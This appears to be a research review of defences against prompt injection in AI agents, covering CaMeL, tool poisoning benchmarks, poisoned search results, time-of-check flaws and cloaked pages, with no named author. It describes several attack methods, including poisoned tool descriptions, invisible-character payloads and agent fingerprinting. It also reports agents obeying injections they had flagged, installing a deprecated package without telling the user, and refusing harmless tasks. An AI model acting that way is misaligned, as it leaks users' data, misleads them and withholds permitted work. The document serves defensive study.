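| Model | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | Successful attacks, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
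|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, multi-CaMeL lowered its score only from 91.1% to 84.4%. Across models, most of the tasks that agents could no longer complete with multi-CaMeL needed an action that became apparent only after the agent had seen some data, when the plan could no longer change.

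With GPT-5.5, multi-CaMeL completed about 21 percentage points fewer tasks and prevented no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. This result supports the best argument against such designs, which is that stronger models may make them unnecessary. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that the benchmark's attacks are fixed, whereas real attackers adapt, and that a large public competition in 2026 found successful attacks against every frontier model it tested. Results also vary between tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation of 720 attempts in which 19% succeeded against a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running with full access. For the strongest models, the main reason to use CaMeL is therefore its guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

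### Giving each tool the least access it needs

Most agents in use don't have a separate planner, but developers can still limit what these agents can reach. If the agent in the harbour example has no calendar tool for this task, the planted text can't make it read the calendar. If its email tool can send messages only to the user's contacts, it can't email the stranger. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) recommends such narrow tools, for example one that runs a prepared database query instead of any query the model writes. It also advises developers to remove permission to change data from tools that only need to read it.

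David C repeats a rule from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have only the access that person would have. Applied strictly, the rule would also block the email to Ana, because the harbour's web editor has no right to send mail from the user's account. CaMeL avoids this problem by separating the roles. The reader has no tools, but the interpreter can still send the email that the planner chose before the reader processed the page.

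The combination of access an agent has matters more than any single tool. An attacker can leak private data only if the agent takes in text the attacker can supply, can read private data and can send data out. Removing any one of these would prevent the leak. Noma Security analysed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), half of the servers that could send data out also took in untrusted text and could read sensitive data.

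Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, consider the host application an especially good place to enforce such limits. It has access to both the tool's input format and the model's proposed call, and it is the last point of control before the tool runs. They found that existing defences focus on the tools and leave the host comparatively unprotected.

### Restricting where data can go

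An agent can leak data without an email tool, because opening a web address sends any extra text in the address to the site's owner. In the harbour example, the planted text might include an instruction to open an address with the calendar entries added to the end.

A list of trusted sites gives only partial protection, because many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses. A strict list also produces so many warnings that people stop reading them. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a different check, called Safe Url. The agent may open an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. An address containing one user's calendar would almost certainly fail. If an address fails, the agent must try another site, or the user sees a warning and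 decides whether to open it.

This check prevents leaks only through the address itself. A page that passes can still contain false information or harmful instructions.

### Asking a person before consequential actions

A confirmation prompt can stop the harbour attack at its last step if it shows the full recipient and message and the user reads them, but users often don't. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran a controlled test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than usual.

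Anthropic addresses this by having an automated classifier review each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. Even after improvements, it missed 7% of a harder set of attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. A classifier can leave fewer decisions to people, but it cannot offer the kind of guarantee that a fixed plan does. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

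Agents can also ask for approval less often and about more important things. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people pay more attention when the question covers a whole task, though plans also give them more to disagree with. Noma recommends reserving approval for irreversible actions. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that organisations prevent staff from switching off approval prompts, though this does not ensure that staff read them.

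### False data and malicious code

Suppose the harbour page contains no instructions but gives a wind speed of 10 knots when the true forecast is 50. The agent follows its plan, the email goes to Ana and no private data leaks, but Ana may sail into a storm. The mechanisms described so far are unlikely to prevent this, since even a careful user would see a plausible number going to the right person. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as a limit of label tracking in general, because several independently built systems fail on the same kind of test. Labels could still help by showing the user that the figure came from a single web page.

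A fixed plan can also make honest errors harder to catch. In some of the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The lead agent's planner had finished before this answer arrived, so the plan continued with the wrong data.

Malicious code inside a tool avoids these controls without having to persuade the model of anything. If the weather program copies saved passwords while it fetches a forecast, CaMeL's interpreter handles only a normal call and a normal reply. The defence is to run the program in a sandbox that has no access to the passwords and can connect only to the weather host. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a sandbox for every MCP server that reads files, runs commands or uses the network. It warns that containers, the usual way to package such servers, do not isolate them strongly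 enough on their own.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that sandboxes take work to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox also cannot block access to what a tool needs for its job, so a malicious email tool can still read the mail it handles. Users cannot sandbox a remote service, so they can only limit the data and permissions that the agent gives it.

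## Whether agents question the tools and sources they are given

Safeguards outside the model matter less if the model recognises hostile text and false claims. Most models did this poorly in 2025. The best models of 2026 rarely follow instructions planted in a tool definition, but many agents still repeat false claims from web pages, and some coding agents install abandoned software packages whose names come from their training data.

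### Poisoned definitions in 2025

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) was the first large benchmark of tool poisoning. It contains 1,348 test cases built around 353 genuine tools from 45 working MCP servers. In each case, the model received a server's genuine tools, one poisoned tool and a harmless request from the user. The poisoned tool's description tried to make the model misuse a genuine tool, so the poisoned tool itself never had to run. For example, a supposed security check told the model to read a private key before creating any file, and a supposed routing rule redirected the user's email to another address. An attack counted as successful if the model wrote the harmful call.

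Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8%. Attacks that changed a detail of something the user had asked for worked best (46.7%), probably because the call still looked like the user's own request. Models rarely refused outright, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction, and in 18.9% of failures it called the poisoned tool itself.

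Stronger models often did worse. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, wrote the harmful call in 14.0% of cases with step-by-step reasoning switched off and 41.8% with it on. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better instruction-following, which helps an attacker as much as a user. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports the same pattern, with attack success rates above 89% on its five most capable models. Its results also suggest that agents scrutinise an instruction less when it comes from a familiar tool than from a new one. If newer models share this tendency, they are less likely to question a tool that turns harmful after approval than one that is harmful when the user installs it.

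These percentages don't apply to today's agents. All the models in MCPTox are now old, and *When the Manual Lies* used models of similar age, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### The same attack on newer models

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models for *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026). They ran each model in 12 configurations, mostly frameworks (software kits for building agents, such as LangChain), against 45 attacks, for a total of 9,720 combinations. The agent received an ordinary request and had access to two servers, one with genuine tools for files and web requests and another that supplied the poisoned text. The researchers put a secret in the agent's working folder, let the tools run, and recorded whatever reached a web server that stood in for the attacker's.

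| Model | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 of 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

Across all 18 models, 22.9% of attacks succeeded. This figure includes runs in which the agent only opened the secret file or called a dummy tool that recorded the attempt and sent nothing. The secret reached the researchers' server in 255 runs, about 3% of the total.

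The newest Claude models also refused openly, which almost no model did in MCPTox. Opus 4.8 gave 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description. But in four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. An application that checked the model's output for such warnings but didn't block the call would still have leaked the data.

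These results contradict the idea that more capable models are generally more vulnerable. Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did much worse than Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each developer has invested in safety training, though their experiment can't separate this from other differences between the models.

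Attack success rates can vary widely between tests. DeepSeek-R1's was 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. MCPTox only required the model to write a harmful call, whereas in an agent framework the model has to complete several working steps. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model completed its tasks without an attack, so a low rate may partly reflect an agent that struggles to use tools. They also took their attacks from published techniques, which developers may have used in training, so a new attack could do better against the models at the top of the table.

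### What the application adds

Shaikh and Montaruli also inspected the frameworks' code and found none that deliberately checks tool descriptions before passing them to the model. Attacks succeeded at nearly the same overall rate in nine of the twelve configurations, between 23.4% and 26.1%. Two others did better by accident. Pydantic AI rejects a tool with the same name as an existing one, which blocked some attacks before the model saw them, and AG2 rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. Differences were sometimes much larger for individual models. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rate varied by 36.5 percentage points among the nine similar configurations.

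Finished applications differ more than frameworks do. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried four attacks on seven applications in November 2025. The attacks used poisoned definitions to read private files, secretly log the user's activity, create a deceptive link and run a program from the internet. In the table, "partial" means the attack ran with some warning or limit.

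| Application | Private files | Secret logging | Deceptive link | Remote program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

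Cursor failed the file test with a tool for adding numbers, much like the one Invariant Labs had used against it seven months earlier. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because most of the applications used Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Cursor used its default selection of several models and Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the safe results also came from the model refusing to cooperate. When a user added a tool, five of the seven applications did not check its definition, and the other two checked it only partly. A user who switched one of these applications to a weaker model could therefore lose much of the protection.

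Developers disagree about who should add the missing checks. Four organisations rejected all five reports that Shaikh and Montaruli sent them. LangChain replied that its library should pass on exactly what a server provides and that validation belongs elsewhere. Microsoft said its AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted, and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet them. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said the host application's review of tool calls protects against rug pulls.

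### When the approval screen omits text

Many applications rely on the user to review and approve tool calls. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline include every field of a call in their approval dialogs, but the user has to scroll sideways to read long values. An attacker can put stolen data in the part that is out of view.

*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, the July 2026 study that described invisible text in definitions, tested eight ways to get an attacker's text to a model through a tool's description, input format, name, error messages or later changes. All eight delivered the text with each of three independently written server libraries. Only the one that used invisible characters left no trace on the approval screen shown to the reviewer.

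Characters that appear blank on the approval screen are a more basic problem than inattention. People who approve almost every request, as Claude Code users do, might catch more attacks by reading carefully, but careful reading can't reveal text that the screen doesn't show. The description looks complete and harmless to anyone who checks it, and the application then records their consent to text they haven't read. To make approval meaningful, the application has to display exactly what the model will receive, with a visible mark for each character that would otherwise be blank, or refuse definitions that contain such characters.

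The study measured which text arrived but did not test whether a model acted on it. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks hidden in unusual characters failed in all 209 valid runs. Their taxonomy describes a different set of invisible characters, so the result may not apply to this technique. Even if it does, the user's approval did not contribute to the protection.

### Software chosen from memory

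Agents also choose which tools to install. If a developer asks a coding agent to "set up a GitHub MCP", the agent has to supply the package name. Glow Labs, a security research group, examined transcripts of coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server. The name appeared to come from the model's training data in 98% of these sessions, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (November 2026). In the other 2%, the user had asked for the abandoned package by name.

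Glow Labs looked only at sessions that involved an abandoned server, so the 98% describes where the bad choices came from, not the share of all installations that go wrong. The figure could still be 98% if agents chose a maintained server 999 times out of 1,000.

In one documented case, GitHub offered its own maintained server, but an agent chose an older one that Anthropic had published as an example and later archived. According to the archive's notice, that server will receive no security updates. Glow Labs found the same pattern in several coding applications and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

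Though not malicious, these old servers have flaws that nobody is likely to fix. Glow Labs found four serious ones. The worst, in a server that controls a web browser, allows a prompt injection to make the agent run any command on the user's machine, even though the user approved only browsing. Glow Labs had seen no attacks that used it. People and agents have downloaded the abandoned packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, so popularity is a poor sign that anyone still maintains a package.

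Looking up a package before installing it may not be enough. In one session, the agent checked npm, the registry that hosts the package, and received a notice that the package was deprecated, meaning its owners advise against using it. The agent installed it anyway and did not tell the user.

### How search agents weigh web pages

An agent searching the web has to choose between sources that may disagree. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces SearchGEO, a test built around 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology that could each lead to a product or service recommendation. The researchers replaced one or three of the ten search results with invented pages promoting a particular brand, and counted how often the agent recommended that brand. They tested each of 13 models on 264 manipulated searches and 44 clean ones.

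| Manipulation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a page | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| False claims hidden in the same way | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 18.2% | 2.4% |
| False claim in the search summary only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| One page that resembles an institution's | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 14.2% |
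| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 0.0% | 2.3% | 52.3% | 72.7% | 24.8% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 0.0% | 2.3% | 50.0% | 65.9% | 37.2% |

Hidden instructions almost never worked, even on the weakest models, but false evidence often did. The pages in the last two rows only make a claim look well supported, and contain no command that a model could recognise and refuse.

The two most resistant models avoided being misled in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often noted that the suspicious search results might be coordinated and relied on the other results. GPT-5.4-mini searched less, which suggests that it answered mainly from its training. Answering from training protects an agent when the right answer is old and well known, but it is less useful for a recent product. In Glow Labs' sessions, the training data was the source of the error.

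In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search many times and write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and generated documents that supported it. The documents varied in style, from research paper to social media post, and in the standing of the institution that supposedly wrote them. The researchers put these documents into the search results of two open-source research agents, each run with three models. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion.

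Without the documents, no report reached the false conclusion. With one document, an average of 54.7% did. With three documents, the rate was 61.0% if they looked like research papers from a prestigious institution, 46.2% if they looked like research papers from an obscure one, and 37.5% if they were written as social media posts from a prestigious one. Appearance therefore mattered somewhat more than the publisher's standing. The publisher had a larger effect on Google's Gemini Deep Research, whose rate fell from 54% for prestigious institutions to 8% for obscure ones. It received the documents through its interface for a user's own sources, which may have made them seem more trustworthy than pages it found online.

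A page's rank in the search results made almost no difference in either study. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the rate was 66.2% when the false documents were at the top and 64.5% when they were at the bottom. Timing had a much larger effect. False documents misled 40.5% of reports when they arrived before the research began and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its conclusions, when it had little chance to find contrary evidence.

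The two studies differ on whether more sources make a false claim more convincing. In SearchGEO, the success rate for Gemini 3 Flash rose from 39% with one source to 77% with three that seemed independent, while repeating the same source had no clear effect. In the other study, results for the open-source research agents changed little after the first document, but the rate for Gemini Deep Research rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three. With so few systems tested, the increase could be a trait of Google's models or a result of the different tasks.

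*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that agents' preferences for particular publishers sometimes completely outweighed a page's content, and that simple prompts often failed to correct these preferences. General warnings have also had mixed results. In SearchGEO, a prompt asking the agent to check its sources reduced successful manipulation from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Zhu and colleagues added a verification prompt, a second agent that checked the finished report, or both, but agents were still misled in 15% to 62% of reports. The checking agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the false document again and count it as support.

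### Doubts that don't change the action

During a long task, agents often fail to recognise misleading documents that their underlying models can identify when that is their only task. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models, using a search tool, had all classified as misleading. Three of those models later ran the research agents and endorsed the false conclusions.

*Beyond Belief* (2026) found a similar gap between judgement and action. Models rated the credibility of a false notice, then could act on it with their tools. Four open-weight models carried out 93% to 99% of the harmful requests, and their compliance had no significant link to their own ratings. Gemini 3.6 Flash rejected every request that involved passwords or payments, but it acted on 48% of false notices about logistics despite giving them low credibility ratings. Its caution seems to have depended more on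 how dangerous the action looked than on whether the notice was believable.

Harmful actions also increased for four of the five models when the researchers left out the credibility rating, and the fifth was already close to the maximum. Tests that ask for a rating first may therefore make agents look safer than they are in normal use. An application could use this effect by asking the model to assess a source before each important action, but the open-weight models' results show that the model's assessment alone is weak protection.

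### Who controls a source

Better models can learn to resist planted instructions, because the text they read often contains signs that an instruction is illegitimate. For example, a weather tool doesn't need a private key, so a request for one is suspicious. The newest Claude models follow planted instructions at low rates, which suggests that training can teach models to recognize such signs well, though not perfectly.

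Training helps less when a malicious tool's wording shows no sign of the attack. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared older and newer models on malicious tools that web pages offer to agents. The success rate of one attack that relied on persuasive wording fell from an average of 35% on the older models to 17% on the newer ones, while that of another stayed at 36%. Two attacks that relied on the malicious tool being among those offered still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time on the newer models.

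An agent cannot establish who controls a source today by reading it carefully. If the publisher of `get_forecast` sold its web address last week, the new owner could leave the tool's description unchanged. The model's training data may predate the sale, and the new owner controls the page. The false logistics notices in *Beyond Belief* pose the same difficulty, because the model did not have access to the facts that would expose them.

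Models that readily accept search results and models that readily reject them can make opposite mistakes. In one SearchGEO test, three invented pages recommended a skill that did not exist. Over 18 cases, GPT-5.5 accepted the fake skill 16 times and GPT-5.4-mini 17 times, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. But when Chen and colleagues gave Claude only genuine search results about OpenClaw, a real agent program, it dismissed the program or its skills in eight of ten cases and gave no useful answer in any. It made no such error in small checks on another skill system and on ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten OpenClaw questions properly, but its tendency to accept search results also led it to recommend the fakes.

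The missing evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a current registry entry, a valid signature or a record of who owns an address. Someone also has to make sure the agent acts on it, as the session with the deprecated package shows. Many coding applications already let other software inspect a command before it runs. Glow Labs' Nadav Claude Cohen suggests using this feature to block abandoned servers from being installed, which would work even when the model has read the warning and ignored it.

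## Experiments with web pages that change or differ between visitors

Unlike a tool definition, a web page cannot be pinned to a fixed version. Its owner can change it while an agent is deciding what to do, or use cloaking to send the agent a different page from the one a person would get.

### Looking something up, then acting on it

Suppose an agent checks a shared calendar, finds a meeting room free at ten and books it. If a colleague takes the room between the check and the booking, the agent acts on outdated information. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduced TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark of such flaws for language-model agents.

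The benchmark uses the 66 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that need at least two tool calls and contain no planted instructions. In 56 of these, one call reads data, such as an inbox or a calendar, and a later call depends on that data not having changed. The share is high because a lot of office work involves looking something up and then acting on it. Nobody altered the data during the tests, so the 56 tasks are opportunities for an attack, not successful attacks.

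Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- They rewrote the user's request to discourage risky sequences, for example by telling the agent to check again just before acting. The number of plans open to the problem fell from 55 to 53.
- A monitor stopped the agent before it completed a risky pair of calls. GPT-4o had picked out the risky pairs in advance from the tools' descriptions. The monitor caught 25% of the risky sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, but only 14% of those that the agent planned.
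- They fused risky pairs into single tools, so that the model no longer stopped to think between the two calls. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of flawed runs fell from 12% to 8%. If each task ran once, that is a drop from about eight flawed runs to five, which could easily be chance. The 12% must also be based on a narrower definition than the hand labelling, which marked 55 of the 66 plans as open to the problem. The evidence for the shorter gap is stronger, but fusing two calls only works when the agent doesn't need to make a judgement between them. An agent that has to read a storm warning before deciding whether to email Ana can't do both in one step.

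### Clicking on a page that has moved on

The tools in TOCTOU-Bench work on simulated inboxes and calendars, but a live web page also runs its own scripts, which load advertisements, refresh prices and open pop-ups while the agent's model is choosing an action. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) studies this problem. A browsing agent captures the page, sends it to a model, typically waits 5 to 15 seconds for a decision, and then clicks. In the paper's example from the Forbes homepage, an advertisement appears during the wait and covers the spot the agent was going to click. The agent then opens the advertisement, which a person would notice and avoid.

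Jiang and colleagues define the flaw by comparing two moments. Let *s*<sub>c</sub> be the state of the page when the agent looks at it and *s*<sub>u</sub> its state when the agent acts. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that an action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. A flaw occurs when

*s*<sub>c</sub> ≠ *s*<sub>u</sub> and Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>c</sub>) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>u</sub>)

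The second condition excludes changes that don't matter to the action, such as a new advertisement at the bottom of the page.

Researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages, which changed on a fixed schedule, and on five real sites, including eBay, Amazon and Yahoo Finance.

| What changes | Cases | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 5 | A subscription box covers the link to an article | 7 of 10 |
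| Content | 7 | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Time limit | 2 | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that passed the layout tests select a named element of the page, such as a particular link. If the element moves, the click follows it, and if it disappears, the click usually fails. The other seven click at screen coordinates and hit whatever is there when the click happens. Selecting a named element doesn't help when a price changes, because the "buy" button is still the element the agent meant to click.

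An agent that rejected every planted instruction could still buy the $700 ticket. But some of the failures were mild. In one case, agents had to report Apple's share price from a page that updates every few seconds, and an out-of-date answer counted as a failure. An expired password only causes a failed login, unless the agent keeps retrying. The purpose-built pages also changed at moments chosen to make the agents fail, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary browsing.

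### Checking the page just before acting

Jiang and colleagues' defence, pre-execution validation, adds a check immediately before each action:

1. When the agent captures the page, a monitor starts recording changes, using functions built into the browser. It notes added or removed elements, new text, altered links and labels, and changes in the size of visible elements. It ignores purely cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour.
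2. The monitor keeps recording while the model decides what to do.
3. Just before the action, the system looks at the record. If it is empty, the action goes ahead.
4. If there is any change on record, the system cancels the action and alerts the user.

They added this check to one of the ten agents, a sample program from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without the check, every case triggered the flaw at least once, and prompting the agent to be careful about page updates made no difference. With the check, no case triggered the flaw, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer.

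A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the click. The researchers used a simple model to estimate an attacker's chances of changing the page during that gap. If the agent's thinking time is equally likely to fall anywhere between *a* and *b* seconds, and the remaining gap lasts *w* seconds, the best chance with a single timed change is *w*/(*b* − *a*). For thinking times of 10 to 15 seconds, that is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. The measured success rates were lower, with 2 successes in 1,000 trials for a change timed at 13 seconds and 3 in 1,000 for a change at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds. Failed attempts are also risky for the attacker, because a change that arrives too early stops the agent and alerts the user.

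The perfect score means that the agent made none of the tested mistakes, not that it completed its tasks. On a page whose price updates every few seconds, an agent that thinks for ten seconds would probably never get to act. Advertisements and other harmless updates can also stop the agent, and the study gives no rate for these false alarms. The monitor can only record changes that reach the browser, so it records nothing if a shop raises a price on its server without updating the page.

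The browser would have to combine the check and the click to close the remaining gap. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an agent could submit each action with a short digest of the element it expects to find, and the browser would carry out the action only if the digest still matched. Browsers don't offer this yet. The idea is close to pinning a tool definition, but researchers rarely connect the two. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found only two on check-to-use gaps. The literature treated these gaps separately from threats to MCP, although both involve something that changes after a check.

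### How a site recognises an agent

Cloaking can work at any time, as long as the site can detect that its visitor is an agent. Many agents identify themselves. A request for a web page normally includes a "user agent", a line of text that names the browser or program, and companies such as OpenAI publish the names that their crawlers and agents use. The visitor's network address can also reveal that the request came from a data centre rather than a home. Software that controls a browser automatically often leaves traces that a script on the page can detect.

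Websites can detect agents that don't identify themselves by how they behave. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, and 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum. Several agents scrolled in jumps and pasted whole passages where people typed letter by letter. A classifier using such behaviour told the agents apart from people and from one another with an F1 score of 0.999 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Using only details of the browser, the score was 0.82. Cloudflare's commercial bot detector caught only one of the seven agents, so most sites probably can't identify agents this way yet. A site also has to send its first page before it has seen any behaviour, although it can change what it sends afterwards.

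Some sites could identify which model is visiting. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, distinguished 14 models by their clicks, scrolls and pauses, with F1 scores of up to 96% when all the models ran in the same agent software. A classifier trained on one kind of agent software did little better than chance on another. Models differ greatly in how likely they are to accept false evidence, so an attacker could use this information to pick out the most susceptible ones.

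The site can send the altered page only to visitors it confidently identifies as agents, and the clean page to everyone else, so it doesn't have to recognise reviewers. A security company's scanner gets the clean page, and so does a user who opens the link to check the agent's answer.

### Zychlinski's demonstration

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, September 2025) describes this attack. Zychlinski, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, built an internal website with documentation for programmers. People saw an ordinary page, but when the server recognised an agent, it sent a page with instructions for the agent to prove its identity using a secret key stored on the user's machine. The coding agent Cursor handed over the key whether it ran Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

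The experiment showed that a server could recognise this agent, and that models from 2025 would give a secret to a page when it openly requested one. It used one application and one site, and Zychlinski doesn't report the number of attempts. The paper supports several larger claims only by argument. These involve a page that looks identical to people and agents but contains hidden instructions, an agent that steals data and then finishes its task so that the user suspects nothing, and a site that evades security crawlers. No crawler or outside reviewer visited the test site.

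In October 2025, the AI security company SPLX ran controlled tests in which it served altered pages to ChatGPT, OpenAI's browser Atlas and Perplexity. According to The Hacker News (2025), a trivial check of the user agent was enough to recognise these tools, without any behavioural analysis.

### Sites that told every visitor something different

The broadest evidence comes from *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026), though its purpose was to find out which crawlers supply which chatbots. The researchers set up 20 websites about invented people and companies, each with ten details that changed from visitor to visitor. One crawler might read that Alice comes from New York, and another that she comes from Los Angeles. Two months later, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot said Alice came from Los Angeles, its information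 had probably come from the second crawler.

Eighteen of the chatbots repeated details that the sites had shown to particular visitors. Ten relied at least partly on the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Claude, for example, gave details that only Brave's crawler had received. To mislead such chatbots, a site may have to show false content to the search engine's crawler rather than the chatbot's own. Six chatbots returned details shown to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers. The invented facts were harmless, and the chatbots had no reason to doubt them. But the method differs from cloaking only in intent, and it worked on most of the systems tested without hidden text or instructions.

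### Hidden instructions on a personal website

*Prompt Injection Experiment* (Monperrus, 2026) describes an April 2026 test on real visitors to a personal website. Monperrus added one of three harmless instructions, chosen at random, to pages of the site in white text one pixel high, so people couldn't see it. An agent that followed the instruction would visit a reporting address and give the instruction's number and its own name.

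Over 11 days, the log recorded 48 requests from outside. Eleven included the instruction's number, but none of those also included a real name. (A second table in the results counts ten partial responses instead of eleven.) Most of the identified visitors were crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Baidu's Baiduspider, not agents working on a user's task.

Even the partial responses may not show that a model followed the instruction. GPTBot sometimes sent the placeholder for the name exactly as it appeared in the hidden text, which a simple program that collects web addresses would also do. Monperrus gives this explanation for the visits of another crawler, Bytespider, but counts GPTBot's as obedience. The log also appears to leave out visitors that read the pages but sent no request to the reporting address, so 11 out of 48 is not a compliance rate.

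Every kind of visitor could receive the same hidden text, so the test didn't involve cloaking. A reviewer who looked at the page's source would have found the text. Someone evidently did find it, because the experiment ended when an unknown person reported the experiment to the hosting company as a policy violation. None of these experiments measures how often malicious sites target agents in real use.

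### Comparing what different visitors receive

Time magazine's website, which legitimately serves different pages to people and AI agents, can be used to practise comparing the two. In July 2026, Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reported that the magazine had made text-only versions of its pages for AI systems and was selling advertisements in them. Lane (2026) requested pages under various names for *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*. A request that claimed to come from Chrome received an ordinary web page, as did Google's and Bing's crawlers. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity received plain text, with an advertisement on about a quarter of the pages. On those pages, the advertisement made up 41% to 70% of what the agent read. The advertisements are labelled "sponsored content".

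Lane's first requests, made with the common command-line program curl, wrongly suggested that Time blocked several of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. When a Python program sent the same agent names, Time returned the text version, with advertisements. Lane concludes that Time's delivery network also examines how a program sets up its encrypted connection, and refuses visitors whose connection doesn't fit the name they give. A malicious site could use the same technique to send a clean page to anyone only pretending to be an agent. Lane therefore recommends repeating every comparison with a second, unrelated program. Saving what the real agent received and comparing it with a separately fetched copy would be safer still.

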